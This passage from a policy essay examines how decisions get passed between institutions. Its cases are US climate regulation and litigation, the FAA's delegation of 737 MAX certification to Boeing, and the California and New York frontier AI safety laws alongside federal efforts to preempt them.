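Ginsburg's practical reasons were that judges lack an agency's scientific and economic resources and that the Act prescribes an order of decision, "first by the expert agency, and then by federal judges". Anyone unhappy with EPA's inaction could petition the agency for a rule and challenge a refusal in court, as Massachusetts had.

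The referral was reasonable in 2011 because EPA had the power and the expertise, and had promised in a settlement with several states to issue a final rule for power plants by May 2012. But the ruling did not depend on EPA keeping that promise, and EPA missed the date by more than three years. In 2012 a federal appeals court applied the ruling to a suit by the Alaskan village of Kivalina, which wanted damages from energy companies for the cost of moving away from an eroding coast. EPA has the power to limit future emissions but not to compensate the village for that cost.

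### The Clean Power Plan, *Juliana* and *West Virginia*

In 2013 Obama said, "If Congress won't act soon to protect future generations, I will." In August 2015 EPA issued the Clean Power Plan, which aimed to cut carbon dioxide from power plants to 32% below 2005 levels by 2030. EPA based its targets partly on changes at coal plants, but mostly on *generation shifting*, which meant producing more electricity from gas, wind and sun and less from coal.

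Twenty-seven states challenged the plan. On February 9, 2016, before any lower court had ruled on its legality, five justices suspended it in a brief order that gave no reasons. The plan never took effect. President Trump's EPA repealed it in 2019, saying that the Act did not allow generation shifting, and issued a much weaker replacement.

While that dispute continued, 21 young people sued the federal government in Oregon in 2015. In *Juliana v. United States*, they argued that the government had promoted fossil fuels for decades while knowing the danger, and so had violated a constitutional right to a climate system that can sustain human life. They asked the court to order a federal plan to phase out fossil fuel emissions.

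A panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, dismissed the suit in January 2020 by two votes to one. Judge Andrew Hurwitz accepted much of the plaintiffs' case, including evidence that they had suffered injuries and that federal policy had contributed to them. But he held that no court could supervise a remedy that required so many policy choices. He "reluctantly" concluded that the plaintiffs, some of whom were too young to vote, must take their case to the political branches or to the voters. He held that even if the other branches had "abdicated their responsibility", judges had no power to take their place.

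Judge Josephine Staton dissented. She compared the government's conduct to shutting down the country's only defences as an asteroid approached, and accused her colleagues of throwing up their hands. She wrote that a plaintiff needs a remedy that would help, even if it would not solve the whole problem, and that judges had managed school desegregation for decades without running every school. Hurwitz answered that desegregation orders enforced a definite right against particular officials, while the plaintiffs' plan would reach across all of energy policy. Both judges thought the danger was grave, but they disagreed about how much supervision a court can take on. The Supreme Court declined to hear a last appeal in March 2025.

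In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court ruled on the Clean Power Plan, though it was no longer in force and the Biden administration did not intend to revive it. Roberts wrote for six justices that a decision of such magnitude "rests with Congress itself", or with an agency to which Congress has clearly given it. He found that a little-used section of the Clean Air Act did not clearly let EPA base emissions limits on shifting electricity generation from coal to gas and renewables. Justice Kagan, dissenting, wrote that Congress had already chosen EPA, and that the Court was now making itself "the decisionmaker on climate policy". She also pointed out that market forces alone had led the industry to meet the plan's 2030 target early.

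EPA could still set limits based on equipment at the plants themselves, and in 2024 it issued standards that relied on capturing carbon before it left the chimney.

### EPA disclaims the power

On February 12, 2026, EPA rescinded the endangerment finding and repealed every greenhouse gas limit on new vehicles. In *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026), EPA called the response to climate change "a decision vested in Congress". It interpreted the Clean Air Act as covering only pollution that harms people through local or regional exposure, and cited the major questions doctrine in support. It argued that limits on US vehicles would be futile because even eliminating all their emissions would barely change global temperature.

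*Massachusetts* is the obvious obstacle to the rescission. EPA replies that the justices decided only that greenhouse gases are air pollutants and never reviewed the 2009 finding. That reply has some merit, since the Court left open how EPA should interpret the other words in the provision, as the law firm Davis Polk's *EPA's endangerment finding* notes. But EPA's 2026 argument leads to the result the justices rejected in 2007, that the Act gives the agency no role in addressing climate change. Although EPA dropped a proposal to base the rescission on doubts about climate science, the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Eliminating the Foundation* (2026) objects that the futility argument is itself a scientific conclusion, that the emissions are too small to matter.

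By EPA's own projections, the rescission will add 8.3 billion metric tons of greenhouse gases by 2055, more than all US transport would emit in four years at the 2022 rate.

Challenges to the rescission began on February 18 in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that reviews such rules, and have moved slowly. *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update* (Menton, 2026), by a blogger who supports the rescission, reports that in April the court set dates for preliminary motions but none for arguments on the merits. The court still had not scheduled those arguments in mid-August. Menton suspects that the judges and the challengers are waiting for a new president. The challengers gave a different reason in their July 29 motion for a 30-day pause, saying that EPA had replaced its futility analysis after the public's chance to comment. The rescission remains in force while the case is pending.

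On September 14, 2026, EPA repealed most of the 2024 standards for power plants, saying that the technology was not available at the scale and pace they required. It also proposed to repeal all remaining greenhouse gas limits on power plants, arguing that Congress never gave it the authority to set them.

### *Suncor* and the state courts

That second proposal undermines *American Electric Power*, which relied on the delegation to EPA to displace federal nuisance suits. If there was no delegation, it is hard to see what still displaces them. Brocker (2026) argues that the rescission could clear the way for such suits. EPA asserted in its draft rescission that they would remain barred and that federal law would continue to preempt state law, according to E&E News' *Here's what could happen when the endangerment finding dies*.

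Plaintiffs had already moved to state courts. Ginsburg had left state-law claims undecided, and courts require stronger evidence of Congress's intent to preempt state law than to displace law made by federal judges. The city and county of Boulder, Colorado, sued Suncor Energy and ExxonMobil in 2018 for the local costs of climate change. In 2025 the Colorado Supreme Court let the case continue, and the companies appealed. *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies* (Kusnetz, 2026) reports that more than two dozen similar claims may depend on the outcome.

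The Justice Department sided with the companies, warning that state judges would "supplant EPA as the primary domestic regulator" (Chemnick, August 2026, *A Supreme Court case may be slowing Trump's next climate rollback*). The Department addressed the vehicle rescission in a footnote to its brief, reminding the justices that EPA had not repealed its separate finding for power plants and other stationary sources. Three weeks before the argument, EPA proposed to disclaim its power to regulate those sources as well.

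The two positions can be reconciled only with a different theory. Michael Gerrard, a climate law scholar at Columbia University, told Chemnick that the Department could still argue that the Constitution itself gives the federal government sole authority over interstate and international pollution, whether or not the government acts. He considered this the weaker argument. It would also mean that nobody would have to regulate these emissions and no state court could award damages for them.

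The justices heard the case on October 5, 2026, and in *The Supreme Court Splinters in an Important Climate Case*, Ford (2026) thought the outcome was uncertain. In *Climate Change and State Authority*, the law firm Beveridge & Diamond expects a ruling before July 2027. Even then, the Court may not answer the main question. It ordered the parties to argue whether it has jurisdiction, since Boulder says the Colorado ruling was not a final judgment and the suit could never have begun in federal court. If the justices agree, the question will go back to Colorado.

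### Can courts push others to act?

Ewing and Kysar (2011), in *Prods and Pleas*, took a more hopeful view of what judges can do with such cases. They argued that when a harm is very large and diffuse, the greater danger is that every branch of government will do too little, whereas lawyers usually describe the separation of powers as a way to stop any branch from doing too much. The overlapping powers that let one branch restrain another also let it *prod* the other into action or openly *plead* with it for help. Ewing and Kysar did not expect nuisance suits to solve climate change, but they wanted judges to take the claims seriously as tort cases, even if the plaintiffs lost. A ruling that the law cannot remedy a proven harm would make that gap clear to Congress and the public, while a dismissal on standing would conceal it.

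*Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) is the best evidence for the view that a court can get another institution to decide. The Supreme Court demanded an answer from the EPA on whether greenhouse gases endanger public health or welfare, and within three years the agency had found that they do and set limits for cars. But the EPA acted only after the 2008 presidential election, and the Clean Air Act required it to regulate once it found a danger. The prospect of EPA regulation was also expected to push the Senate into passing a climate bill, but it did not.

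Pleas have a poorer record. Hurwitz's opinion in *Juliana* is close to what Ewing and Kysar had in mind, since he described the harm at length before ordering the case dismissed, but Congress set no limit on emissions afterwards. It did pass the Inflation Reduction Act, with large subsidies for clean energy, in August 2022, six weeks after *West Virginia*. It is hard to credit the judges for that, because Democrats had been negotiating the package for more than a year. They passed it without Republican votes under a budget procedure that avoids the filibuster but is poorly suited to emissions limits.

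Ewing and Kysar could fairly object that their proposal hasn't been tested. The Supreme Court decided *American Electric Power* on displacement and the Ninth Circuit decided *Juliana* on standing, so no judge in either case ruled on liability. A trial in Boulder would be a better test. But courts can also block limits on emissions, and the most effective judicial intervention after 2007 was probably the 2016 order that stopped the Clean Power Plan.

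### Did Congress decide by not legislating?

Many lawyers would say that this history leaves no question unanswered. Congress has known about climate change since the 1970s. It has paid for research, required inventories of emissions and subsidised clean energy, but it has never directed an agency to limit greenhouse gases. It debated a national cap at length and did not pass one. On this view, a bill that fails to become law has been considered and rejected, and an agency that then imposes something similar is overruling the legislature. Roberts relied on this history in *West Virginia* when he wrote that Congress had "conspicuously and repeatedly declined" to enact such a program.

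The argument is strong against the Clean Power Plan, which resembled the cap that the Senate would not pass. It is much weaker in general, because Congress also declined to take EPA's power away. Besides Murkowski's resolution, the Congressional Research Service lists failed bills to exclude greenhouse gases from the Act in 2011 and 2017, and a failed bill to include them in the Congress of 2023 and 2024. The 2011 bill passed the House. Congressional inaction can't have approved both outcomes, since in 2010 it left EPA with a power the Supreme Court had recognised, and in 2026 it leaves in place EPA's claim that no such power exists. Stevens had said in *Massachusetts* that Congress's later failures to legislate are no evidence of what it meant when it wrote the Act.

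The closest Congress came to deciding on greenhouse gas limits was in the 1970s, when it defined air pollutants broadly and told EPA to judge which ones were dangerous.

### The four questions

Congress had the power to decide on greenhouse gas limits throughout this period. EPA had it too, at least for vehicles, unless the courts now narrow *Massachusetts v. EPA*. Federal judges had some power over interstate pollution until 2011, when they held that Congress had displaced it. Each later referral went to a body with the power to act, but few of those bodies were required to use it.

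| Decision | Left to | Could the receiver act? | Did it have to? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPA's refusal, 2003 | Congress and the president | Yes | No |
| *Massachusetts*, 2007 | EPA | Yes | It had to give a lawful answer, with no deadline |
| *American Electric Power*, 2011 | EPA | Yes | It had to answer petitions, but could refuse limits |
| *Juliana*, 2020 | Congress, the president and voters | Yes | No |
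| *West Virginia*, 2022 | Congress | Yes | No |
| EPA's rescission, 2026 | Congress | Yes | No |

New vehicles had to meet federal greenhouse gas limits from the 2012 model year until EPA chose to end them. EPA also wrote carbon rules for existing power plants in 2015, 2019 and 2024, but none reached its compliance date. Five Supreme Court justices voted to block the 2015 rule in 2016, and the D.C. Circuit struck down the 2019 rule in 2021. Power plant emissions fell anyway, because natural gas and renewable energy became cheap.

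EPA's refusal in 2003 was buck-passing, because the Supreme Court later held that the agency had the power it said it lacked. The rescission is harder to classify until the courts rule. If they accept EPA's reading of the Act for power plants as well as cars, the agency is right to stop regulating, and the justices in *American Electric Power* left the states to rely on a regulator that had no power to help them.

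## The Boeing 737 MAX and safety approval delegated to the manufacturer

Unlike the EPA, which now denies that it has power over greenhouse gases, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has never denied its power over aircraft. No airliner can enter service in the United States without its approval. But the FAA lets manufacturers' own employees do much of the checking, and it relied on them heavily for Boeing's 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Mark and Scher based their approval system for AI models partly on aircraft certification, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has also proposed aviation-style testing.

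### How a manufacturer's employees act for the FAA

The FAA has delegated some of its certification work for more than fifty years. It used to appoint individual engineers inside each company, who dealt directly with FAA staff. In 2005 it introduced *Organization Designation Authorization* (ODA), under which an authorized company chooses which of its employees will act for the agency. These employees review safety analyses and decide whether parts of a design comply with the regulations. During the MAX's development, Boeing called them authorized representatives, and a Boeing vice president ran the unit they worked in.

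The representatives owed a duty to the FAA but depended on Boeing for their pay and promotion. In 2015 Boeing agreed to pay $12 million to settle a group of FAA enforcement cases. The FAA had found that some people meant to represent it were representing Boeing instead, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives said they had experienced "undue pressure".

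Congress then widened the practice. The FAA Reauthorization Act of 2018, for which Boeing and other manufacturers had lobbied, required the agency to "delegate fully" every function listed in a company's approved manual. The FAA could take a function back only if an inspection or investigation showed that safety required it. Before the Act, the FAA could keep work for itself without giving such a reason. President Trump signed the Act 24 days before the first crash, but the FAA had certified the MAX in 2017, so the Act can't have caused the plane's problems.

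### How MCAS escaped full review

The MAX is an update of a plane the FAA first certified in 1967. Its larger engines, mounted further forward, tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. To counter this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that lowers the nose by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measures the angle at which the plane meets the air. If that sensor failed, the software could push the nose down in normal flight.

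In 2013 Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as part of an existing system, because presenting it as new might bring more FAA scrutiny and pilot training. An internal email the House committee obtained shows that one of the authorized representatives agreed to the plan.

MCAS at first operated only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) found that the FAA initially kept the review of the related safety documents for itself, but later delegated it to Boeing. The Joint Authorities Technical Review was a panel of specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. Flight tests had meanwhile shown that the MAX handled badly at low speed when close to a stall, so in 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the maximum amount it could move the stabilizer at one time from 0.6 to 2.5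 degrees.

When Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, it did not update the certification plans or some of the safety analysis to describe the change. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that the FAA's engineers could not have learned from the documents Boeing submitted which sensors MCAS used or how far it could move the stabilizer. Some FAA staff had heard of MCAS, but information about it was scattered among documents and went to separate groups.

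Boeing's own staff knew more, because a company test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake in a simulator, and he judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds, during which the stabilizer would move only a little over one degree. Boeing took that figure from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know that a fault is coming, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies to support the guidance.

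In 2016 an authorized representative asked colleagues what would happen if MCAS received faulty sensor data or activated repeatedly. Both happened in the crashes. His colleagues dismissed some of his concerns or failed to investigate them thoroughly, and he did not pass them on to the FAA. According to the House committee, no rule required representatives to report such concerns. Boeing's procedures also required them to try to resolve a problem within the unit before taking it to the FAA's engineers.

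The House committee found that Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, approved MCAS without fully understanding it. Boeing removed MCAS from the draft manual for pilots, so the FAA board that assesses pilot training was not fully aware of it. The FAA certified the plane on March 8, 2017. *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, a 2021 audit by the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, although both the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process.

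### The decision after the first crash

On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air plane in Indonesia triggered MCAS more than 20 times before the pilots lost control, and all 189 people on board died. On the plane's previous flight, a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit told the crew to cut power to the stabilizer, and they recovered.

Nine days later the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions for this kind of emergency to the flight manual, but let the MAX keep flying. In December an FAA risk analysis estimated that, without a change to the software, the MAX fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency waited for Boeing to finish the change. On March 10, 2019, MCAS brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

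The FAA made this decision itself, so delegation to Boeing can't explain all of what went wrong.

### Could the FAA certify everything itself?

Defenders of delegation mainly argue that no regulator could employ enough experts to do without it. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 people, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, while the FAA office that oversaw it had 45, of whom 24 were engineers. That left two technical staff for each of Boeing's aircraft programmes. In March 2019 the FAA's acting administrator, Daniel Elwell, told a Senate hearing that the agency would need roughly 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. Most other aviation authorities also delegate, partly because a manufacturer's engineers know its product best.

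Delegation had also coincided with an excellent safety record. By October 2019, only one passenger had died in a US airline accident in more than ten years. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that extensive delegation does not in itself make flying less safe if the regulator is involved closely enough.

This is a good argument for delegating the thousands of routine checks in a certification project, but not for delegating MCAS. MCAS was one new system that could move the plane's controls without the pilots. The FAA could have examined it without 10,000 more people, but it needed to know that the system was new and important. Other authorities publish criteria for choosing what to review themselves, such as novelty and the consequences of failure, but the Joint Authorities Technical Review could not tell how the FAA chose. The panel believed that if the FAA had been involved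 in certifying MCAS, Boeing would probably have made the design safer.

Delegation can also weaken the expertise a regulator needs to supervise the delegated work. The panel thought some FAA engineers may have lacked the technical insight to judge Boeing's work because they had been so little involved in it.

Defenders of delegation could reply, with some justification, that concealment was the real problem, since a company that hides test results can mislead government inspectors too. But the authorized representatives were supposed to watch Boeing from the inside on the FAA's behalf, and the FAA did not hear of the danger even though one of them saw it.

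Keeping safety approval inside the FAA would not have fully solved the problem either. The House committee found that FAA managers had sided with Boeing against their own engineers over the MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection. In a survey drafted in February 2020, 56% of the FAA's aircraft certification staff said outside influence on the agency was too strong and was affecting safety.

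### Who answered for the crashes

Families of the 737 MAX victims had little chance of holding the FAA liable because of *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984). That case arose from a 1973 lavatory fire that killed 123 people on a Boeing 707 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The airline and victims' families sued the United States, arguing that the FAA's predecessor had negligently certified a plane whose waste bin did not meet the fire safety rules.

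The Supreme Court ruled unanimously against them. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the government for negligence, but not over choices that involve policy discretion. The justices held that these include the FAA's decisions about how to divide its limited staff and which parts of a plane to spot-check. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that the FAA's duty is to promote air safety, "not to insure it", and that the manufacturer is responsible for making a plane that complies with the safety rules. *Varig* therefore makes delegation legally safe for the FAA, much as *Chaney* makes it safe for an agency not to enforce a law.

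In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had misled the FAA about MCAS. The same day it filed an agreement to hold off prosecution if Boeing reformed. In 2022 a jury acquitted Mark Forkner, a former Boeing chief technical pilot and the only person to stand trial. In May 2024 the Department announced that Boeing had broken the agreement. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal that December. In May 2025 the Department asked him to dismiss the charge in return for $1.1 billion and further promises of reform from Boeing.

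O'Connor granted the government's motion to dismiss the conspiracy charge in November 2025, although he thought the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability". He held that he could not refuse merely because he disagreed with prosecutors about the public interest. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Judge O'Connor Grants the Government's Motion to Dismiss the Conspiracy Charge* (2025), a post by the families' lawyer, Paul Cassell, argues that the judge underestimated his power. Cassell cites precedent that a judge may refuse a dismissal that is "clearly contrary to manifest public interest".

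No higher court has settled which of them is right. In 2023 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, told the families that it was too early to challenge the 2021 agreement. In *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), the court held that it was now too late, because the agreement had stopped binding anyone once Boeing broke it. It added that the law on victims' rights gave it no jurisdiction to review the dismissal. In May the court refused to rehear the case (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*).

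Civil suits against Boeing have gone further. In August 2026, Naoise Connolly Ryan, whose husband died in the Ethiopian crash, heard the company accept full responsibility for it in open court (Finn, 2026, *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash*). The same month, a federal jury in Illinois awarded $29 million to the family of a United Nations engineer who died on that flight (Law360, *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash*).

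### The 2020 reform and Boeing's powers today

The FAA cleared a revised MAX to fly in November 2020. A month later, Senate Commerce Committee staff reported that Boeing had improperly influenced FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. Boeing's original assumption about that reaction time had been badly wrong.

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act that December. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that moves the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA may not delegate its findings on a critical design feature until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will respond. It must also approve each employee a company picks to act on the FAA's behalf. A supervisor who interferes with those employees can face a civil penalty.

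These rules address the MCAS failures quite directly, but they still rely on the manufacturer to disclose what it knows. In 2021 the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General doubted that FAA oversight could reliably detect the next serious risk in Boeing's unit. In 2024 an expert panel created by the Act found that Boeing could still retaliate against unit members through their pay.

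Boeing has since regained a different delegated power, the authority to issue airworthiness certificates for individual planes as they leave the factory. The FAA withdrew this authority for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In September 2025 it began letting Boeing issue the certificates in alternate weeks. The FAA found similar production quality whether it or Boeing did the inspecting, and it restored the authority in full in July 2026 (Shepardson, 2026, *FAA restores Boeing authority to certify 737 MAX, 787 planes*).

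But the MAX crashed because of its design. Boeing never lost its broader authorization to have employees check designs, and the FAA renewed that authorization for three years in 2025. *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the FAA certified the largest version of the plane on October 20, 2026. Under a 2022 law, airlines have three years from that approval to fit every MAX with an additional check on its angle sensors.

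### The four questions

The FAA had the power to approve or reject MCAS and could have reviewed it itself. Instead, it delegated the detailed work to Boeing's representatives and then made the final decision by certifying the plane. This would have satisfied the Supreme Court's condition in *Consumers' Research* that an agency using a private body must keep the final say, but having the final say does little to ensure safety if the regulator doesn't know what it is approving.

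Boeing's representatives had the authority, the information and a duty to the FAA to act, so delegating to them was formally principled deference. They did reach a decision, but the delegation failed because their employer had a large financial interest in the answer. Authority, information and duty are not enough if the people asked to decide lack independence, which is also a concern when AI developers hire their own auditors.

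Airlines flew the MAX for 22 months before the grounding. Until the Lion Air crash, they relied on a certificate that the FAA had issued without understanding MCAS. After that crash, the FAA had its own estimate of the danger and chose not to ground the plane right away.

The Justice Department decided whether Boeing would face trial. Judge O'Connor was right to leave that decision to the department if he had no power to overrule it, but if Cassell is right about the precedent, O'Connor had that power and gave it up.

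## State AI safety laws and the federal effort to override them

California and New York, the first states to pass laws on catastrophic risks from frontier models, let each developer write its own safety rules and then hold the developer to them. Even Boeing's employees, when they checked the 737 MAX on the FAA's behalf, applied rules that the FAA had written. Congress has passed no comparable law, but since 2025 President Trump and some members of Congress have tried to stop states from regulating AI. Blocking the state laws without a federal replacement would make the developers' rules voluntary again.

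### Newsom's veto of SB 1047

California's first attempt, SB 1047, was stricter. The bill, which the legislature passed in August 2024, would have required safety tests for models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to send safety plans to the state attorney general and be able to shut down any model they directly controlled. The attorney general could have held them liable if such a model caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Brice (2024) pointed out in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* that the bill would in effect have set the national standard because no federal law existed.

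Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to regulating models by their cost and the amount of computing used to train them. He thought this could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to even a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone was using it in a high-risk setting. He wrote that any law should rest on evidence about where AI capabilities were heading.

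Newsom wrote that "California will not abandon its responsibility" and rejected the argument that the state had no role in regulating national security risks from AI. He said a California-only approach might well be justified, "especially absent federal action by Congress". But the first body he listed as gathering the evidence he wanted was the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI. The institute could publish guidance but could not make a developer follow it.

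By vetoing the bill, Newsom decided that developers would not have these particular duties. He left open what duties they should have instead, and nobody was obliged to come up with an answer. This was mild buck-passing, because he kept a part in the decision and promised to work with the legislature on a replacement, which he signed exactly a year later.

### What SB 53 and the RAISE Act require

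The replacement, SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It therefore selects models by size, the feature of SB 1047 that Newsom had criticised most. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in future and need further legislation. SB 53 omits SB 1047's oversight board, shutdown requirement and liability for harm.

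SB 53's central clause requires each large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a *frontier AI framework*, a document describing how it manages catastrophic risk. The statute's text, archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists ten subjects that a framework must cover, including cybersecurity, outside testing and the risk of a model evading oversight during internal use. A risk counts as catastrophic if a model could foreseeably contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, or a model escaping its developer's or user's control.

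Large developers must also publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new model. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, although the law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was stronger when legislators first passed it in June 2025. That version would have barred a large developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to changes she wanted. The changes, which she signed in March 2026, replaced much of the text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. They also removed the ban. The final text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE)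 Act*, has a clause on frameworks that is nearly identical to California's, though New York is stricter on some details.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe it happened |
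| Summaries of risks from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses | Every three months, or on another schedule the office accepts |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

Illinois has since enacted a third law built around frameworks, transparency and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

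### How the developer sets its own standard

Both laws require a framework to cover "defining and assessing thresholds used by the large frontier developer" to identify models that could pose a catastrophic risk. They define what counts as a catastrophe but let the developer decide how close a model may come to making one possible before it needs safeguards.

Under SB 53, one developer could add safeguards as soon as a model gives a beginner any useful help with making a pathogen, while another could wait until the model can guide the beginner through every step. The second developer would accept more risk, but both would comply with the law if they published their thresholds and kept to them.

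Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* allows California to penalise a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". Only the attorney general can bring a case. The maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to be penalised.

A developer can also change its framework. It has 30 days after a material change to publish the new version and a justification, but it doesn't need any official to accept the justification. So it could relax a threshold shortly before releasing a model that the old threshold would have held back. Vague promises also protect the developer, because the attorney general has to show that it broke one. Broad delegations protect agencies from judges in the same way.

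New York goes a little further by forbidding a large developer to operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. The statement covers the company's identity, ownership, offices and contacts but not the model's safety, so the requirement is not a safety licence. The new office may write rules to carry out the act and may require more disclosure, but the act does not expressly let it set a limit on risk.

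### The case for this design

There are good reasons to start this way. Developers know more about their models than any state agency does, and a threshold written into a statute in 2025 might have been obsolete by 2026. California's legislature found that the leading developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, but some gave too little information to protect the public. A law that makes those promises binding still lets a company drop them when a competitor moves faster, but the company has to do so publicly and explain why.

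Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act, compares it to New York's cybersecurity rules in *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*. Those rules require companies to run a security programme, document it and report breaches. Bores argues that they formalised what responsible companies already did, and that Wall Street did not move to Delaware to escape them.

The comparison with banks is only partly reassuring. A bank with poor security loses its own money and customers, so it has a strong reason to choose a sensible level of protection. Most victims of an AI-assisted biological attack would have no dealings with the developer, so the developer has less reason to consider their losses when it sets its thresholds. California's legislature found that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care", but SB 53 does not impose a general duty on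 developers to take such care.

The laws would be easier to defend as a first step if they also set out what comes next. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates each year, but only to the definitions of which models and developers the law covers. Starting in 2028, New York's office must report any changes it recommends making to the act itself. That leaves more room to propose actual limits, though legislators may ignore the report.

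### The moratorium and Executive Order 14365

In May 2025, while the states were writing these laws, the House of Representatives passed a large budget bill with a moratorium that would have barred them from enforcing most AI regulation for ten years. In the Senate, the moratorium's supporters tied it to federal broadband money and then considered shortening it. Weinberg's *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug* notes that Anthropic's Dario Amodei had called the ten-year ban "far too blunt an instrument". On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

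The vote is one of the clearest decisions anyone in Washington has made on the subject. Senators almost unanimously rejected a specific proposal to override state AI laws. They did not decide what developers owe the public, and they left states free, but not required, to decide it.

Trump then tried to limit state laws without Congress. In December 2025, he signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also directed the Commerce Department to identify state laws the department considered onerous and to make states with such laws ineligible for some leftover broadband funds. Trump also asked the FCC to consider a federal disclosure standard that would override conflicting state rules, and the FTC to explain when federal consumer law displaces state law. The order called for a bill to preempt state AI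 laws except those on child safety, an exemption that would probably protect many state laws on companion chatbots.

An executive order can't displace a state law by itself. The law professor David Rubenstein writes in *Federalism & Algorithms* (2025) that federal law can preempt state law, but the absence of federal law cannot. The task force therefore needs another legal basis. One option is the *dormant Commerce Clause*, which bars states from discriminating against interstate commerce or burdening it excessively, even where Congress has passed no law. But the Supreme Court narrowed that principle in 2023, when it upheld a California law on how pigs must be raised if their pork is sold in the state, even though most of the farmers affected are in other states. A law that applies equally to developers inside and outside California should be hard to strike down on this ground.

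A federal agency can preempt state law only within the power Congress gave it, and neither the FCC nor the FTC has a statute written for frontier models. *Loper Bright* and the major questions doctrine make it risky for an agency to regulate AI under an old statute, and they should make it just as risky for an agency to use an old statute to block state AI regulation.

The main court fight has been over Colorado, which Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* treated as the test case in October 2026. Trump's order singled out Colorado's law against discrimination by AI systems. A ruling on that law would be only a weak guide to the future of SB 53, because SB 53 requires disclosure about catastrophic risks and doesn't restrict what a model may output. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal move towards preemption since December 2025 and says no president or agency can erase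 state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

### The search for a federal statute

Only Congress can clearly settle the matter, and in March 2026 the White House sent it a legislative framework that called for preemption. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, said he wanted a bill "as expeditiously as possible". A week after the framework's release, Axios' *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift* reported that Republicans were split over children's safety online, copyright and data centres. Representative Kat Cammack played down a verdict against Meta and YouTube for making addictive products, while Senator Josh Hawley called it "hugely significant" and wanted to ban AI chatbots for minors. Democrats disagreed among themselves about a proposed halt to building data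 centres.

AI regulation is therefore a crosscutting issue in Graber's sense, which helps explain why a party that controlled Congress and the White House did not pass the president's framework. The White House avoided one of the divisive questions by proposing to leave copyright to the courts. That proposal is easier to defend than most such referrals because judges must rule on the copyright suits already before them.

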